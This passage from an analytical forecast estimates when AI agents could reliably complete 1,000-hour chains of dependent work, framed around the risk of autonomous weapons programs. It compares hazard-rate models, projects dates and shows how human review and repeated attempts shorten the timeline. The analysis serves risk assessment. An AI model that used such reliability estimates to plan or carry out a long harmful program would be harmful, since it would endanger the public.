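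The same model should also attempt software projects that would take a skilled person as long as the laboratory projects. If it completed half of the software projects and a fifth of the laboratory ones, researchers would need about 39 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should record waiting time separately from working time, because idle time doesn't show that an agent can sustain work for that long.

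The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to METR. METR says this is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, one of which it puts at $2.9 million. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and enough participants to detect a doubling in the completion rate would cost almost $9 million at the same cost per participant. METR suggests that AI companies could jointly fund such trials or that government institutes could run them.

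If the model did about as well in the laboratory as on software tasks of the same length, METR's horizons would be a reasonable guide to how long an agent could run a physical program, at least with good equipment and competent staff. A large gap would be harder to interpret, because it might close quickly once companies began training models on laboratory work. Researchers would need to repeat the projects with each new generation of models to see whether the gap was shrinking.

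## How long the time horizon would have to become, and by when

The shortest program considered above is a chain of 1,000 hours of dependent work, and the best public agents have a reported 50% horizon of about 40 hours. At the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about 17 months for agents to reach even odds of completing a whole program of that length without human intervention.

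But 50% is an arbitrary threshold. A group that could tolerate several failures might accept a 10% chance of success, while one with enough material for a single attempt would want something closer to 90%. To estimate when agents will reach those levels, we need a curve that relates an agent's horizon to its chance of finishing much longer tasks. The leading candidate curves give estimates for today's agents that differ by a factor of more than a million.

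### Half-lives

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. He took it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machines last. Assume that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, however far it has already got, with hours measured in human working time. Its 50% horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and its chance of finishing a task of t hours is

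2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing one week's work, a 25% chance of completing two weeks' and about a 6% chance of completing four.

This is the formula p^n again, with hours in place of steps. Ord's version is easier to apply because nobody has to decide what counts as a step. The formula gives the same answer for an hour of work whether one divides it into six pieces or 60.

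The curve also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, but the difference from the prediction is within the margin of error. Ord took the generally good fit as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

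People did not fit the curve as well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have had well under a 1% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20% of them. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, though he noted that pooling testers of different ability could produce the same pattern.

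### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton then fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve described earlier, 2^(−(t/h)^κ), which matches Ord's curve when κ is 1. He found κ below 1 for every model he tested, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on.

Ord changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. In his February 2026 note, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reads the estimates for agents as clustering around 0.6, at the low end of the range Hamilton gives.

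When κ is 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about 60% each time the work completed grows tenfold. An agent with a 40-hour horizon still has a 50% chance of getting through its first week. If it does, its chance of getting through the second is 70%. In the unlikely event that it gets through 24 weeks, its chance of getting through the 25th is 89%.

METR's own curve, which is log-logistic, is a third candidate. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance of success is h / (h + t), where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task length. The table compares all three curves for an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

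| Length of task | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate (κ = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 87% | 77% | 83% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 34 million | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 4,000 hours | Almost zero | 1 in 59,000 | 1% |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a task of a day or a week, but for a 1,000-hour program it determines whether success is practically impossible or merely unlikely. The horizon itself matters much less for a program that long. If METR's horizons were too low by a factor of 2.3, the chance of success with κ = 0.6 would rise from 0.8% to about 5%, whereas switching from a constant hazard rate to κ = 0.6 multiplies the chance by about 280,000. Anyone who cites a horizon as proof that an agent could not possibly finish a long program is therefore relying mostly on an assumption about the curve.

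### Which curve to believe

METR's data aren't enough to choose between the Weibull and log-logistic curves. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven models, with a slight overall advantage for the log-logistic. The curves nearly coincide in the middle of the data and diverge at the ends, where there are few measurements. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart for very easy tasks could require more than 10,000 tasks.

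Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance. But he notes that it makes the 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does, and he thinks the main lesson may be that nobody knows how reliable agents are at that level.

OpenAI's figures for its researchers' everyday tasks offer a rough independent check on the curves. Tasks in its four-to-eight-hour range should take about twice as long as those in its two-to-four-hour range, so each curve predicts the success rate on the longer tasks from the rate on the shorter ones.

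| | Shorter tasks, actual | Longer tasks, constant hazard rate | Longer tasks, κ = 0.6 | Longer tasks, METR's curve | Longer tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 31% | 30% | 35% |

A constant hazard rate fits poorly in both months, while the other curves fit reasonably well. The check has weaknesses, since the task lengths are estimates and researchers may give agents only the more manageable of their long tasks. It also covers tasks that take a few hours, so it provides little evidence about tasks that take a few months. Still, it comes from a different company and a different kind of work, and it supports the same conclusion as Hamilton's result.

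The falling hazard rate is harder to interpret. It could mean that agents learn a project as they go, or only that they fail the hard tasks early, a possibility Ord raised in his original paper.

This difference is large for a weapons program. Suppose that one long task in twenty suits an agent, giving it a half-life of 400 hours, and that the agent has no chance on the rest. It would succeed 18% of the time on a suitable task of 1,000 hours, so its average over all tasks of that length would be 0.9%, almost the same as the figure for κ = 0.6. But its chance on any single task would be either 18% or zero. The translation of Bun would probably be suitable, because it had existing code and automatic tests. A weapons program with slow, ambiguous tests probably would not be, and its chance of success could be far below 0.8%.

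Hamilton and Ord both noticed that κ has hardly changed as models have improved. Better models fail less often at every point in a task, but their hazard rate does not fall faster as the task goes on. Hamilton warns against reading much into this, because the estimates for weaker models are poor. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ closer to that of humans, since its 50% horizon was impressive and its 80% horizon only average. It did not, and he says he is "pretty puzzled."

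A change in κ to the human value of 0.37 would matter a good deal, because an agent with today's 40-hour horizon would then have a 10% chance of finishing a 1,000-hour program. But the human value also implies that a person would need a 50% horizon of about 160,000 hours, or 80 working years, to have a 90% chance of finishing the same program. People complete six-month projects more often than that suggests, which is a reason not to take the Weibull curve literally for people or AI.

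### The horizons and their dates

The next table shows the 50% horizon an agent would need for each chance of finishing a 1,000-hour program, and when the trend would reach that horizon. The dates assume that the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and that it doubles every 3.6 months. The projection starts at the release because METR's trend relates each model's horizon to its release date.

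| Chance of finishing | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate (κ = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 hours (July 2027) | 135 hours (March 2027) | 110 hours (February 2027) |
| 50% | 1,000 hours (January 2028) | 1,000 hours (January 2028) | 1,000 hours (January 2028) |
| 90% | 6,600 hours (November 2028) | 23,000 hours (June 2029) | 9,000 hours (January 2029) |

Measured from September 2026, the waits are about 10, 17 and 26 months with a constant hazard rate, and 6, 17 and 33 months with κ at 0.6. A falling hazard rate therefore brings the first danger sooner, because it raises the small chance of success on a long task. It also delays dependable performance, because agents keep failing early on tasks they ought to manage.

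Even if the trend holds perfectly, persistence would stop being an obstacle gradually, with agents taking between 16 and 27 months to go from a 10% chance of success to a 90% chance. The choice of curve seems to matter much less for these dates than for today's chances, because with exponential growth, curves whose odds differ by several orders of magnitude give dates only a few months apart.

These dates start from rounded figures in a press report. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, separately used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models have a horizon of 30 to 40 hours. If 30 hours is right, every date moves back by six weeks.

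The table below uses METR's published figures and relies on neither source. It starts from METR's time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, applies each of METR's three doubling times and uses κ = 0.6.

| METR's doubling time | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | December 2026 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | May 2027 | May 2028 | January 2030 |
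| 196 days (models since 2019) | December 2027 | July 2029 | December 2031 |

A 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 62 hours by September 2026 on the 89-day trend, 36 hours on the 131-day trend and 25 hours on the 196-day trend. The reported work week is closest to the 131-day figure, so May 2028 is probably a better date for even odds than August 2027. That is only four months later than the date from the press figures. The uncertainty in the starting point matters more, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spreads the date for even odds from July 2027 to October 2028 on the 131-day trend.

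A reanalysis from the end of November 2026 suggests that the growth rate is the more trustworthy part of METR's data. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in those times in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A change of that size would shift the 17-month wait by less than two months either way.

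The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to its stronger testers. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

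### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes the assumptions behind the previous dates, again with κ at 0.6.

| Assumption | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-hour program, 40-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Early 2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Doubling every 1.8 months | Late 2026 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
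| 20,000-hour program | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2030 |
| Horizon ten times shorter in the laboratory | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| OpenAI's everyday research tasks, at their own rate of growth | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 20,000-hour program, horizon ten times shorter, doubling every 7 months | Early 2032 | Late 2033 | Mid-2036 |

Multiplying the work in a program by a given factor adds a fixed delay, because the time horizon has to double a fixed number of extra times. Twenty times the work adds 16 months at the reported pace. The 20,000 hours are the total labour of ten people in a year, so they overstate the longest chain of dependent tasks. In the two-year program described earlier, that chain is at most 4,000 hours, which adds about seven months.

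Each factor of ten by which horizons are shorter in the laboratory also adds a year. The factor of ten is a guess. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, though from very different starting points, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If horizons were a thousand times shorter in the laboratory, agents would reach even odds of completing a 1,000-hour program in early 2031, three years later than in the first row. That assumes laboratory horizons would grow as fast as software horizons, which is doubtful while companies find laboratory work much harder to train on.

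OpenAI's researchers provide a starting point based on real work. If the October horizon of about two and a quarter hours, calculated earlier, doubles every five months, agents would reach even odds of completing a 1,000-hour project of that kind in mid-2030. This row deserves some weight because it needs no conversion from benchmarks to ordinary work, but its growth rate is estimated from only two dates.

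The later dates depend most on how fast the horizon doubles. METR's study of Anthropic is the main reason to consider a faster pace. If progress on the company's capability index has doubled in speed, and growth in the horizon has too, the doubling time would be about 1.8 months. Public data give a similar figure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the old rate of 15 points a year implies a doubling every four months, close to what METR measured, and Anthropic's newer rate of 29 points a year implies one every two months.

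Under the fastest assumption, agents would already have close to a 10% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task. That is hard to reconcile with how public models behave, and their horizons have shown no such acceleration. Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent speed-up at Anthropic is a return to normal. Even so, the fast row is not much more speculative than the slow ones, and leaving it out would need a justification.

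Under the three unfavourable assumptions combined in the last row, agents still reach even odds in 2033. Such assumptions delay that date, but the limit would be permanent only if the horizon stopped growing or if tasks became much harder for agents at some length beyond those METR has tested.

### An estimate of January 2029

According to one forum estimate from 2026, AI agents would have a 50% chance of completing month-long plans autonomously by January 2029. The estimate assumed a starting time horizon of five hours that doubles every seven months. With a month counted as 160 hours, reaching that length takes five doublings, or 35 months.

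With a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and a doubling every 3.6 months, the same milestone comes in April 2027, 21 months earlier. About two-thirds of that difference is due to the higher starting point and the rest to the faster doubling. The estimate was reasonable when it appeared, since seven months was METR's long-run doubling time. It also put three-month plans below a 10% chance until mid-2028. With the newer inputs and the estimate's κ of 0.7, they would pass 10% around January 2027.

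According to the estimate, if a downturn in AI investment slowed the doubling time from seven months to 14, the most dangerous milestones would arrive one to two years later. A similar slowdown is still possible despite the fast progress of the last few months. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months to 7.2, the date at which an agent has even odds of completing a 1,000-hour program would move from January 2028 to the middle of 2029.

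### How far the arithmetic reaches

Although METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer for its January suite, the data still stop at about 30 hours. A 1,000-hour program is more than 30 times that long, and the horizons needed for a 90% chance are hundreds of times longer. A 23,000-hour task would take one person over 11 years, and no group of testers will ever attempt one, so that figure is best read as a measure of reliability.

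Extrapolation has already gone wrong over much shorter periods. In January 2026, according to Cotra, METR's long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The figure reported in November was about twice that. The trend was off by one doubling in ten months despite six years of data, which suggests that forecasts of two or three years could easily be off by a year.

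The curves also treat every hour of a program as alike. Suppose a program needs ten different kinds of work, and each has an independent 10% chance of being one the agent always fails at. The program then has at most a 35% chance of success. A longer average horizon would not raise that maximum unless it also removed those weaknesses. Any program would include the kinds of work that agents are worst at now, such as judging whether a strategy still makes sense.

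These dates are forecasts of when agents could sustain long tasks, not of when they could produce a weapon. An agent that could sustain 1,000 hours of work in 2028 would still face the obstacles that stopped Aum Shinrikyo and any safeguards on the model.

Human help shortens the required horizon and brings the dates forward. If a competent person reviews the work every month and can correct it, the agent needs a horizon of about 160 hours, which the trend would reach in April 2027. With weekly review, the agent needs about 40 hours, which the best public agents reportedly have already, at least for software.

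Repeated attempts could also help, but how much depends on the curve. To have a 50% chance of completing a 1,000-hour program at least once, an agent with today's 40-hour horizon would need about 23 million attempts with a constant hazard rate, 83 with κ at 0.6, and 18 on METR's curve. If the hazard rate falls only because some tasks suit agents and others don't, no number of attempts would be enough for a program that doesn't suit them.

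Once agents have a 10% chance of succeeding per attempt, seven independent attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. A group could run all seven at once if the work were done on a computer, but in a physical program where each attempt took six months, seven in a row would take three and a half years. If the trend held over that period, agents released in the meantime would have a better than 90% chance of finishing on a single attempt.
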